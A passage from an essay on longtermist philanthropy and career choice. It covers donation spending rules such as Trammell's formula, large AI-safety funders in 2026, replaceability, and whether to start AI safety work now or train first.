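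A more serious objection is that the event in dispute can be what ends a trend. Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Each meal is good evidence that the chicken will eat tomorrow if the owner's plans stay the same, but no evidence about when those plans will change.

Suppose one person expects a permanent lock-in of values in 2040 and another expects it in 2900. Both would predict that influence rises from 1600 to 2026, because both expect the lock-in after 2026. The rise is equally likely on both views, so it cannot help us choose between them. It supports only the forecast that influence will keep rising unless something settles the future first.

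MacAskill can accept this, because he treats the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in as separate from influentialness. But then, even if his inductive argument is correct, a donor deciding whether to save also needs to know how likely the opportunities are to disappear before anyone can use the savings.

AI increases both the knowledge gained by waiting and the risk of waiting. If it brings a century of progress in a decade, as MacAskill now thinks more likely than not, a donor who waits ten years might gain a hundred years' worth of knowledge. But lock-in would also be most likely during that decade, so the donor might learn what to do only after the chance to do it has passed.

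### Patient philanthropy

MacAskill thinks longtermists should by default practise patient philanthropy, which means investing their resources for later use. If civilisation could last for billions of years, someone who waits two centuries loses only a tiny part of the future they hoped to improve. Over those two centuries, money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold. If investments grow one percentage point faster than the world economy, the fund's share of that economy becomes seven times as large. The second figure is a better guide when donors compete for staff or political influence, because everyone else will be richer too.

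Better knowledge adds to this. In MacAskill's example, a donor has a 60% chance of using her resources well. Passing them to someone with an 80% chance raises their expected value by a third. A fund earning 5% a year would match that gain in about six years, so over two centuries investment growth could easily matter more than better knowledge.

The case for waiting is stronger if mistakes do harm. MacAskill's example gives a bad decision a value of 0, but he warns elsewhere that if we are morally mistaken enough, even our best efforts might make things worse. If a bad decision is instead worth −1, the donor's expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the later person's is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, three times as much. Waiting for better knowledge is therefore most valuable where a well-meant project could do harm, as in deciding which values an AI should enforce.

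Savings can also fail to do any good. *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* lists three main causes: an existential catastrophe, expropriation, and value drift, in which the people in charge of the money stop sharing the donor's aims. The longer a donor waits, the more likely it is that one of these will happen.

### How much to spend each year

A simple rule brings these considerations together. Let *r* be the yearly return on investments, *d* the yearly chance that the opportunity to do good disappears, and *n* a measure of how quickly returns to spending diminish. The share of the fund to spend each year is

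*s* = *r* − (*r* − *d*)/*n*.

The rule is a rearrangement of a formula from *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2024). Trammell derives it for a single household that spreads its spending over unlimited time, where *d* is the household's impatience, or how much less it cares about a benefit for each year of delay. A donor who cares equally about all times can still use the formula, because a 1% chance each year that a benefit becomes impossible reduces its expected value at the same rate as discounting it by 1% a year. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* applies the same formula to a charitable portfolio and traces the result to the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928.

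The measure *n* is defined so that doubling the amount spent in a year divides the value of the next pound by 2ⁿ. When *n* is 1, the rule reduces to *s* = *d*, so a donor who sees a 3% yearly chance of losing the opportunity should spend 3% of the fund each year. When *n* is higher, very uneven spending is more wasteful, so the share moves closer to the return *r*. Spending a share equal to *r* would keep the fund at a constant size. The table uses a return of 5% and an *n* of 1.5.

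| Yearly chance that the opportunity disappears | Share to spend each year | Yearly change in the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7% | +3.3% |
| 0.2% | 1.8% | +3.2% |
| 5% | 5% | none |
| 7% | 6.3% | −1.3% |
| 20% | 15% | −10% |

A donor with $10 billion would spend about $170 million in the first year according to the top row and $1.5 billion according to the bottom one. The fund grows for centuries in the top row, while only about an eighth of the money is left after 20 years in the bottom row. Believing that a transition is near therefore changes the advice from letting the fund grow to spending it down.

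It has to be very near, though. Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over a century comes to about 0.2% a year if spread evenly, which hardly changes the patient answer. Christiano's 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years is about 5% a year, the rate at which the fund stops growing. At 20% a year, there is an even chance that the opportunity will be gone within a little over three years.

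The opportunity could also disappear if advanced AI goes well and makes the world permanently safe, because the donor's money would no longer be needed for that purpose. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should therefore still use a high *d* if they expect AI to bring either catastrophe or lasting safety soon.

MacAskill's trend has the same effect in the rule as a lower *d*. If growing knowledge makes each pound 1% more valuable every year, the equivalent reduction in *d* is one percentage point. With a *d* of 0.1%, the share to spend then falls from 1.7% to 1.1%, a cut of more than a third. With a *d* of 20%, it falls only from 15% to 14.3%. The inductive argument therefore matters much more to a donor who expects centuries of ordinary history than to one who expects a transition within a few years.

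The rule assumes that *d* never changes, which is unrealistic for anyone with a view about AI. Someone might put the risk at 20% a year for the next decade and much lower after that if nothing has happened by then. They should spend quickly but keep a reserve in case the forecast is wrong.

It also doesn't always give a best plan. If *n* is only 0.5 and the return is 5%, a best plan exists only when *d* is above 2.5%. Below that, spending more slowly is always better, yet never spending anything is the worst plan. MacAskill denies that his reasoning implies people should wait forever, because each generation that waits has less future left to influence. Once knowledge improves slowly enough, that loss will exceed the benefit of further delay.

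### When other donors are less patient

Most of Trammell's paper is about two donors who fund the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient donor pays for everything until their money runs out, and the patient donor starts spending only after that.

With a return of 5%, an *n* of 1.5 and equally large funds, a donor who discounts the future at 0.1% a year would wait about 11 years before spending, while a donor who discounts it at 20% spends first. The impatient donor would also spend faster than they would alone, starting at almost 19% of their fund a year instead of 15%, because they know the patient donor will take over. Trammell shows that there are many other equilibria, including some that are better for both donors, so this is not a firm prediction.

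A patient donor with a small share of the money in a field may do best to save everything, even if the field has good opportunities now, because others are already funding current work. Trammell calculates that a law forcing such a donor to pay out a minimum each year could set back the donor's aims almost as much as confiscating the fund. In 2021, two American senators proposed minimum payouts for accounts in which donors set money aside for charity. Trammell also reports a survey of donors in effective altruism. Of the 377 who answered, 44% gave later benefits no less weight than earlier ones, while 10% discounted them by at least 5% a year. Donors who agree about nearly everything else may therefore want to spend on very different schedules.

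### Why labour differs from money

All of this concerns money, which can be saved until it is needed. Someone who decides that 2060 will be a better time to act cannot save their working hours from 2026 until then. They can only use those hours to build up something that lasts, such as skills, research, new recruits or savings from their pay.

Savings, training and research last in different ways. $20,000 saved at 5% a year grows to about $53,000 after 20 years. Training helps a person achieve more later, but only until they retire. Research can stay useful for centuries if it answers a question that later people will still care about. MacAskill's list of gaps in our knowledge includes some candidates.

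The number of people who share an aim can compound, as invested money does. If each person recruits one more every ten years, the number doubles each decade, which is growth of about 7% a year. This is why MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment. But the growth cannot continue indefinitely, recruits can change their minds, and at some point people have to stop recruiting and do the work.

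A patient worker therefore has a harder task than a patient donor, who can leave the money invested by default, while the worker has to find something worth building this year. The donor also eventually depends on workers. A fund that had grown 17,000-fold would be of little use without people who knew how to spend it, and the number of such people is unlikely to have grown nearly as much.

### What large donors did in 2026

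Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has been spending much faster. It had given away about $7 billion since 2011 and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026 alone, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

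Coefficient Giving increased its commitments to AI safety from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and expected them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which reports these figures, the head of that work gives two main reasons for the urgency. One is that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, sooner than many experts used to expect, which corresponds to a high *d* in Trammell's rule. But the writer adds that most of the work would be worth doing even if AI took much longer.

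The other reason to give now is that many new donors may soon arrive. Organisations need time to hire and make plans, so money given to them today is worth more than money given in two years, and grants that start or expand AI safety groups now will let later donors spend well. This would be a good reason even in an ordinary century. Giving now for this reason is also a kind of patience, since part of the purpose is to make future money more useful.

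Coefficient Giving has sped up its giving to global health for similar reasons. In July it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as a one-off surge. Four months later, Coefficient Giving added $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria.

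Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, says that Tuna and Moskovitz have long wanted to spend faster, and that he expects much more money for global health in the coming years. Donors do the most good when total funding is fairly even over time, so it makes sense to give more before that money arrives. Under the formula for diminishing returns, if total spending in a field quadruples and *n* is 1.5, the last pound does only an eighth as much good as before.

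Several other reasons to give sooner also don't depend on living at a pivotal time. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Good Ventures' assets had grown by about 50% since the end of 2023. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* mentions cuts in government aid and new technologies, both of which create more good opportunities, although it adds that progress in AI raises the stakes. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, Tuna regretted waiting for more data before funding work on lead poisoning, because lead damages children's brains irreversibly. Donors who wait can permanently lose chances to do good in any century.

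The same funder has sharply sped up its spending in a field where hardly anyone thinks the next few years will determine the far future, so its spending on AI safety is weak evidence that it has accepted the hinge hypothesis, and even weaker evidence that the hypothesis is true. Shorter AI timelines probably still explain part of the increase, since the organisation has set up a team to plan for transformative AI within a few years.

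In November, it was still uncertain whether the expected donors would appear. Stan (2026) pointed out in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that the next wave of money depended on two AI companies listing their shares. Anthropic has since listed at a value of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. But KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and that sceptics question how much money will be available. The historian Benjamin Soskis expects these donors to act more urgently than earlier ones because they sense extreme danger and promise, though he says few technology executives have given away everything they intended to.

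Spending the money well would be difficult in any case. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world did that job. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes how Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could seek out founders and projects themselves.

Suppose, for illustration, that the co-founders' whole $112 billion went to AI safety. At 15% a year, donors would have to spend $16.8 billion in the first year, or $280 million for each of 60 grantmakers. Even the patient rate of 1.7% would come to $1.9 billion, compared with the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026. Donors who are convinced that the transition is near may therefore have to spend more slowly than the rule recommends until more people can do the work.

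## From a pivotal period to a choice of work

A donor who believes that a transition is near can respond by spending faster. Someone choosing a job has a harder decision, because most people can do only one job at a time. Many nevertheless move straight from "this period is pivotal" to "I should work on AI safety". That inference relies on five premises:

1. The period is influential, so effort spent now does an unusual amount of expected good.
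2. Its outcome runs through a problem that people can identify, in this case the safety of advanced AI.
3. More work on that problem helps.
4. This person would add something that others would not.
5. No other claim on the person outweighs the good they would do.

Even together, the five premises don't quite establish the conclusion. They could all be true of preventing engineered pandemics too, so someone who accepts them still has to compare the options.

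### Who rejects which premise

MacAskill rejects only the strongest claim about our influence, that we are among the most influential people ever. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI spreads slowly is a bigger problem for the premise, because if they are right, hardly anyone can do much to change the result.

Other people doubt that the outcome depends on AI safety. Karnofsky's *How to make the best of the most important century?* cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Some thought there was less than a 5% chance that AI systems with the wrong goals would drastically reduce the value of the future, others thought the chance was above 95%, and answers fell almost everywhere in between. The survey left out people who think the whole idea is confused, so informed opinion in general is probably more sceptical.

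Someone can also agree that the present is influential but attribute that to other opportunities, such as inexpensive ways of saving lives. A malaria researcher could accept the first premise and conclude that she already has the right job.

The claim that more work helps has critics on both sides. Some researchers think nobody can make very advanced AI safe without a radical conceptual breakthrough, so they consider most current safety research nearly useless. People who dismiss the danger think making developers more cautious does harm by delaying technology that would improve lives.

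People who reject either of the last two premises may still accept every claim about AI. They may think that an equally good candidate would do the job anyway, or that they have a stronger duty to their children or patients.

### What one more person adds

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had not taken the job, another surgeon would have performed 95 of them just as well, so her counterfactual impact is five lives.

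Career advisers have changed their minds about how much replaceability matters. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) gives three reasons why a person may add more than the surgeon does. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary. The top candidate might be much better than the next one, and employers often report that hiring is hard. And the person who misses out is free to do good somewhere else.

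These possibilities can matter a lot. Imagine a job in which the best candidate would do 100 units of good and the runner-up 80, so that the best candidate seems to add 20. If there is a one-in-four chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, the expected gain is

0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40.

If the runner-up would also do 20 units of good elsewhere after losing the job, the gain rises to 55.

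*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives a reason to expect less impact from taking a job. In most cases the next-best candidate would have had similar values and skills, and so would have done much the same work. This is especially likely at an organisation whose mission attracts people to it. Someone who cares about AI safety might differ more from the runner-up in an ordinary government department, though she might also have less influence there.

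According to *Replaceability concerns and possible responses*, leaders of about 25 organisations in effective altruism said it would take very large sums of money to compensate them for losing a typical recent hire. But losing someone who has already learned the job is worse than having hired the second-best applicant at the start. The leaders also had a reason to make the work sound valuable, since they wanted people to apply.

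80,000 Hours adds that if a person's true impact is half of what it appears to be, half of a large benefit is still large, and so is half of a large harm. This matters to anyone considering a job at a company they distrust. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with a family to support, who can get a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take his place. If only consequences matter, he should accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the importance of George himself doing the work he condemns. Someone who considers AI companies reckless faces George's choice when a friend urges them to join before a less careful person does.

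### A worked comparison

A simple way to combine these considerations is to multiply the chance of getting a useful role by the person's advantage over the next candidate and by the value of the work. The advantage is the share of the work's value that would be lost if the next candidate did it instead. Suppose a woman who runs a vaccination programme is thinking of moving into AI safety. The numbers below are invented and cover the next five years.

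| Option | Chance of getting the role | Advantage over the next candidate | Value of the work | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 0.1 | 0.2 | 100 | 2 |
| Current public-health job | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |

She thinks AI safety work is ten times as valuable as her own, yet she would do more good by staying. She already has the public-health job, and a successor would achieve only half as much because she knows the clinics and officials so well. Switching would do more good only if the value of AI safety work were above 250, since 0.1 × 0.2 × 250 = 5, which is the value of staying.

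Her beliefs about the period affect her choice by changing the value she assigns to the work. Suppose she arrived at a value of 100 by assuming a 20% risk of an AI catastrophe, and that the value is proportional to the risk. The lowest answers in the survey of AI risk researchers, around 5%, would reduce the value to 25, and the highest, around 95%, would raise it to 475. She should switch if she thinks the risk is above 50%. Proportionality is doubtful at the highest risks, though, because many people who think catastrophe is nearly certain also think little can be done about it.

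Facts about the job can matter just as much. If there is a good chance that the AI safety post would stay empty without her, her advantage might be 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the value of the work would only need to exceed 125.

The comparison assumes that she has to give up her present job before she knows whether she will get another. If she can apply while she keeps it, she has a 10% chance of doing 20 units of good (0.2 × 100) and a 90% chance of continuing to do 5:

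0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5.

That is better than 5, so she should apply, as long as applying reduces her contribution by less than 1.5 units, or about a year and a half of her current work. If she gets an offer, she should take it. People who are unsure whether they could get a useful role therefore have much more reason to apply for one than to resign first and hope to find one.

### Whether "most important ever" matters to a career

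The woman in the example can do all of this without knowing whether she lives at the most influential time in history. A graduate who starts work today will probably retire around 2070, so she needs to know whether effort on some problem is unusually valuable between now and then. How those decades compare with 1600 or 2500 does not affect her choice, because she cannot work in those years.

MacAskill rejects this kind of argument. He says that if a later time is even more influential than ours, an obvious strategy for longtermists is to send resources to that time, so whether ours is the most influential or merely enormously influential affects what they should do. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* he calls saving money and building a movement "buck-passing" strategies, and treats them as the main alternative to reducing existential risk directly.

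His reply is correct about money, but nobody can save working hours. For the woman in the example, the reply therefore only adds some jobs to her options, such as teaching successors. To choose between those jobs and direct work on AI safety, she has to judge whether the people she could help later will be in a much better position than she is, but she doesn't need to rank the period she lives in against all others.

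The general reasons for thinking the present is influential, such as fast growth, don't help her choose between direct work and teaching, because they apply about as well to the next few centuries. To favour direct work, she would need a more specific reason, such as that AI will probably settle something permanently before her students finish their careers.

MacAskill and Karnofsky disagree about how probable the hinge hypothesis has to be before it should affect what people do. MacAskill finds it plausible that longtermists should put significant resources into the work that would be best if the hypothesis were true, even if its probability is only 0.1%. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky says he isn't sure this follows. He and his colleagues acted as they did because they saw a really good chance that this was the most important century, or at least one of the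 most important.

The worked example shows why they can disagree. Suppose AI safety work is worth 100,000 units if the hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false. At a probability of 0.1%, its expected value is 100, and the woman should keep her job. At 0.25%, it is 250, and she should be indifferent. But if she raises her estimate of the work's value from 100,000 to 10 million, she should be indifferent at a probability of only 0.0025%. When the probability is tiny, her decision depends almost entirely on an estimate of the stakes that nobody can check. At 10%, the work would need to be worth only 2,500 if the hypothesis is true, which is much easier to defend. Karnofsky's caution seems right for someone who would give up a lot to change careers.

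### If only people alive today count

A person can also reject longtermism and still have a strong reason to work on AI safety. If there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone within the next few decades, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now alive is 400 million. If 10,000 people working on the problem together reduced that risk by a tenth, they would save 40 million lives in expectation, or 4,000 each. Someone who gave $20,000 a year for 40 years to a charity that saves a life for about $5,000 would save 160.

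The result depends heavily on how much the work helps. If the 10,000 people reduce the risk by 0.1%, each saves 40 lives, and the donor saves more. At a reduction of 0.4%, each person saves as many lives as the donor. One more person will also usually add less than the average, because earlier recruits will have taken the best projects. The philosopher Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman similarly argue that governments' ordinary cost-benefit tests would justify spending much more to prevent catastrophes, even if they counted only present citizens.

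This route depends on timing more than the longtermist one does, because a catastrophe in 2120 would kill hardly anyone alive today. It also covers fewer problems, since a constitution that AI enforces for a million years would mostly affect people who haven't been born yet. Someone who takes this route has good reason to work on preventing a near-term AI takeover, but much less reason to work on how countries should eventually divide up the stars.

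### What Karnofsky concluded

Karnofsky was far more confident that this could be the most important century than about what to do about it. *How to make the best of the most important century?* ranks several ways the transition could go. In the worst, AI systems with their own goals take control. In the next worst, countries race to use very advanced technology to outgrow or attack each other. Negotiated rules would be better, and the best outcome would be for the world to delay every irreversible step until people had thought carefully about what future they wanted.

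People with what Karnofsky calls the "caution" frame want AI developers to slow down and rival governments to cooperate. People with the "competition" frame think it matters most who builds transformative AI first, so they want to speed up the countries or companies they trust. An action that looks vital in one frame can look harmful in the other. For instance, an engineer who helps a fairly careful company get ahead may be making the future safer or speeding up the race. Karnofsky gave both frames serious weight, but he expected people to overrate competition because speeding up AI is lucrative and exciting, and because people are too confident about which side is the good one.

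In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky therefore declined to end his series with a call to action. He described his mood as "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance". He asked readers to take whatever robustly good actions they could and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act later. Among the actions he considered robust were research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), research on the open strategic questions, work towards governments with better values, and building a community of people who share these concerns. 80,000 Hours said of the practical implications, "We're not yet sure", and then offered nearly the same list.

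Even these actions were less safe than they seemed. One of Karnofsky's examples of alignment research was training AI to summarise text with human feedback. OpenAI used the same general method to build ChatGPT, whose success after November 2022 intensified the race that proponents of the caution frame warn about. Spreading concern about AI has also had mixed results, since that concern helped motivate the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic. The research and warnings may still have done more good than harm, but people who share Karnofsky's aims disagree about this.

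By 2023 he had a much more concrete list of jobs, which went beyond research. He thought one more good person in information security might help as much as one more in alignment research, because thieves could steal a powerful AI and use it recklessly. Security is also easier to enter, since people can learn it from experts outside AI. He recommended work in government and think tanks, in election campaigns, in forecasting, and in organisations that help others find useful careers. He was more hesitant about general roles at AI companies, and thought it reasonable to believe that such work did more harm than good. He also disclosed that his wife was the president of Anthropic and held shares in it and in OpenAI.

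In *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, Karnofsky reported in January 2024 that well-developed organisations now had promising openings, many of them suitable for people who knew little about AI. The current 80,000 Hours guide, *Which careers help the most people?*, includes earning money to donate and communicating neglected ideas among its five routes to impact. So even someone who accepts all five premises doesn't have to become a researcher.

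Some of this work also limits how much a person loses if they are wrong about AI. In *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky points out that a person who becomes good at rising through a bureaucracy keeps that skill if they later switch causes. An expert in one narrow method of testing AI systems would find it harder to switch.

### How much morality can ask

A belief in enormous stakes can seem to justify almost any sacrifice. *Are we living at hinge of history* (2020) quotes Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, as saying that states have a long history of taking draconian measures against threats, and that the greater the threat, the more severe the emergency powers. Some researchers who want to prevent catastrophic technologies have argued that the world may need constant surveillance of everyone.

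The personal version of this problem is older than concern about AI. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Since people still die of diseases that are cheap to prevent, this would already require most people in rich countries to give away far more than they do. The hinge hypothesis makes that demand larger.

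The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may give their own interests and projects more weight than an impartial observer would, but a large enough benefit to others can still outweigh them. Suppose a father may count harm to his family 100 times as heavily as harm to strangers, and moving abroad for a job would be as bad for his family as losing one year of good life. The move then counts as a loss of 100 years. If the job would save ten strangers 40 years of life each, the 400 years gained outweigh that loss and he has to go. Some estimates of what an AI safety career achieves are far higher than ten lives, so the extra weight would give his family almost no protection.

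Anyone who thinks he is permitted to stay needs a limit that applies however high the stakes are. The most natural one is that parents owe certain things to their own children and may not withhold them just because strangers would gain more. Most people believe something like this. It does not excuse every preference, since a child who would mildly dislike a new school has a much weaker claim than one who needs a parent's daily care.

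Duties to existing work are usually easier to meet. The woman who runs the vaccination programme should not walk out during an outbreak, but she can give notice and train a successor. This would also reduce the loss from her leaving, which is already part of the comparison.

### Relying on other people's judgement

Few people can assess the claims about AI for themselves, so most rely partly on researchers and career advisers. But advice for a general audience can mislead an individual. *The career and the community* (2019) argues that a headline phrase such as "skill gap" may lead people to focus on skills and neglect reputation, contacts and money. They might do less good over their lifetimes than if they had stayed on their original path, especially since people can usually make the biggest difference late in their careers.

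Advisers also change their minds. 80,000 Hours later decided it had overstated replaceability, the point that someone else would take a job if you turned it down, which anyone who had turned down a charity job for that reason was relying on. Experts disagree with each other too. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving once asked two of the world's few leading experts about a question that tens of millions of dollars depended on, and they gave contradictory answers.

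It is still reasonable to defer, but to different people on different questions. AI researchers know more than outsiders about which projects in their field look promising. An employer knows how strong the other applicants are, and *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* suggests asking the hiring manager how much difference one's application would make. People know better than anyone else what they owe their families and what kind of work they can keep doing for years, so a community leader has no special authority over the fifth premise.

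### Believing that everything depends on the next year

Karnofsky had met people who thought that living at the most important time in history meant working constantly and giving up holidays. He considered this a very bad idea. From what he had seen, going "all in" made people less open-minded, damaged their mental health and led to worse decisions. He thought good judgement was much of what separates useful work from useless work. He advised finding a suitable job and working about as hard as one would at any other.

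This is one person's observation, but research on working hours gives it some support. The economist John Pencavel analysed records of British munitions workers in the First World War and found that those who worked 70 hours a week produced little more than those who worked 56. Doing research is very different from making shells, but tiredness probably harms it at least as much.

There is less evidence about the distress itself. In 2021, the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and her colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. More than 45% said that their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. The survey cannot show how many would have been distressed anyway, and people may react differently to AI. Still, the result makes it plausible that believing in a global catastrophe can impair people who are trying to prevent one.

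Part of the distress may come from confusing the importance of the period with the importance of one's own work. In the earlier example, 10,000 people together reduce a 5% risk of extinction by a tenth, so each of them raises humanity's chance of survival by about one in two million. That is well worth a career, but not everything depends on any one person.

Burnout can also lose more work than extra effort adds. Suppose very long hours would raise a researcher's output by a quarter for ten years, but might make her burn out and leave after two. She would produce 12.5 normal years' worth of work if she lasted and 2.5 if she burned out, compared with 10 at an ordinary pace. The long hours raise her expected output only if her chance of burning out is below 25%.

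This reasoning holds only if the years after the next one matter, because otherwise burning out in the second year would do no harm. Even very worried forecasters rarely believe that only the next year matters. Christiano estimates a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15% chance within three. On those estimates, nearly three-quarters of the three-year risk comes after the first year, when a researcher who had burned out would no longer be there to help.

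## Acting now or training first

Someone who decides to work on AI safety still has to choose between starting at once and first building career capital, the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that raise what a person can achieve later. This choice depends heavily on AI timelines. If the decisive period is near, starting late is the bigger mistake, because the chance to help may have gone before the training ends. Specialising early is the bigger mistake if that period is far off, because the person spends decades achieving less than they could have with more training. Donors face a similar problem in Trammell's spending rule, but they can change their rate of spending every year, whereas someone who leaves a doctorate halfway through gets much less than half its value.

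The older advice in effective altruism favoured training. In 2019, *The career and the community* argued that most people in the movement should spend at least the first few years of their careers building career capital rather than doing good directly, although the writer warned that many of the post's claims were unsubstantiated.

### A model with two dates

Suppose AI safety work counts only before a decisive moment, after which people can no longer change how AI turns out. A person who starts now does 1 unit of work a year. A person who trains for three years does none in that time, then 2 units a year. If the moment comes after *T* years, the first has done *T* units and the second 2(*T* − 3). These totals are equal when *T* is 6.

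Nobody knows the date, so suppose year 2 and year 20 are equally likely. Starting now yields 2 units in the first case and 20 in the second, an average of 11. Training first yields 0 or 34, an average of 17, so it is clearly the better choice despite an even chance of yielding nothing.

This treats a unit of work as equally valuable whenever the moment comes. If a unit is worth *w* times as much in the short scenario as in the long one, starting now is better when

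2*w* + 20 > 34,

so *w* has to be above 7. The threshold also depends on how likely the short scenario is. In general, *w* multiplied by the odds of the short scenario has to exceed 7.

| Chance that the moment comes in year 2 | Weight at which starting now wins |
|---|---|
| 20% | above 28 |
| 50% | above 7 |
| 65% | above 3.8 |
| 80% | above 1.75 |
| 90% | above 0.8 |

People who are nearly certain that time is short don't need to give that scenario extra weight when deciding whether to act now or train first. Everyone else has to ask whether work is worth so much more in that scenario.

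### What could justify a weight of seven

The usual argument for acting now is that if advanced AI arrives soon, few people will have had the chance to help. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that most of the world does not take a near-term intelligence explosion seriously, so those who take it seriously have unusual influence while companies and governments are still deciding what to do. It is also easier to foresee how companies will build advanced AI if they build it soon, with methods much like today's.

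The argument from small numbers can produce a large weight. Suppose the value of one more worker is inversely proportional to the size of the field when the moment comes. A weight of 7 then requires the field to be seven times as large in year 20 as in year 2, which means growth of about 11% a year. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough Forethought research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. At those rates, the weight would be about 6 to 56.

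But the calculation assumes that a unit of work has its full effect in both scenarios, and it may have hardly any effect within two years. Researchers have to finish a project, and then a company has to adopt the result. Some international agreements need many steps that must happen in sequence. If only a fifth of the work begun now would take effect in time, a weight of 7 falls to 1.4.

MacAskill and Taylor also consider how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They estimate that the 2035 future is worth 30–50% more than the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and 55–90% more than the 2045 one, mainly because they expect authoritarian countries to have more influence by then. These differences are far too small to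 produce a factor of 7 in either direction, so a weight that large must come from how much one person can reduce the risk.

Forethought's advice depends on what people can already do. Researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately should plausibly focus on the short-timeline scenario. Funders should lean towards the medium-timeline one, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. Work on improving a future without an AI takeover, such as preventing coups, probably does the most good if advanced AI is more than ten years away. Someone who still needs three years of training has less reason to hurry than people who can start now.

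A person's view of the danger can favor preparing for either an early or a late AI transition. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the remaining danger to come from unusually early AI, which is a reason to prepare for that case. Someone who thinks an early transition would almost certainly end in disaster may prefer to prepare for a later one, where success is possible. Delaney finds the reasons to prepare for an early transition slightly stronger, and tentatively suggests that people plan for the date by which they see a 30% chance of the transition having happened.

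That small adjustment can reverse the decision. Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034, which puts his 30th percentile at roughly 2028. The model breaks even in late 2032, so a person with his forecast should train if they plan for the median and start now if they follow Delaney. But planning for any single date ignores how unequal the stakes are between short and long timelines. The even-odds example favours training only because the long scenario leaves so many years to use it.

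### The appeal of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued for acting now in an appeal subtitled "Spend 2027 working on AI safety" (80,000 Hours, *Archive*, 2026). She addressed people who think superintelligence may be only a year or two away, many of whom had spent years building career capital. She asked them to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas.

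Her reason was that AI companies are getting close to handing AI development over to their own models. If that speeds up progress as much as some experts now expect, she thinks the world could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, with AI systems that nobody can control or switch off. For anyone who does not run a leading AI company, 2027 could then be the last year to make a difference. She acknowledged that there might be more time. In the past, she had tended to say "maybe" when people working on other problems asked her whether to switch, because many of them were already saving children's lives or sparing animals from cruelty.

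She supported the deadline with arithmetic by Claire Zabel, who leads the Short Timelines Special Projects team at Coefficient Giving. If switching takes three months, someone with a year left has nine months of useful work. Waiting one month removes one of those nine, or about 11% of the good the person could still do. Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders and also supports some of the groups she recommended.

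The arithmetic is right if there is only a year. If there are five years, three months of switching leave 57 useful months, and delaying by a month loses less than 2% of them. The percentage also does not show how much good is at stake, because it is highest for the people who can do least in the time. *Stop applying and get to work* describes about seven months spent mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, with discouraging results. Someone who took that long to find a post would have five useful months left in the year, and would lose a fifth of them with each month of delay. Someone who needed eleven months would lose everything by waiting a month, but that would be only one month's work.

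How quickly newcomers become useful therefore matters as much as the forecast. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a defender of such work says that many people, including some university students, start contributing within a year of getting involved. That is encouraging if the decisive moment is three years away, but a year of preparation would use up most of 2027.

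Rodriguez's request is easier to justify than the belief behind it, since people who apply while keeping their present jobs risk little. She also acknowledged that switching is difficult. Organisations want people who already understand the field, rejections are likely, and 80,000 Hours' advisers find that people fairly often drop out once they see how much work a switch takes. Resigning, leaving a degree or spending one's savings requires much more confidence in the short date.

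### The case for building skills

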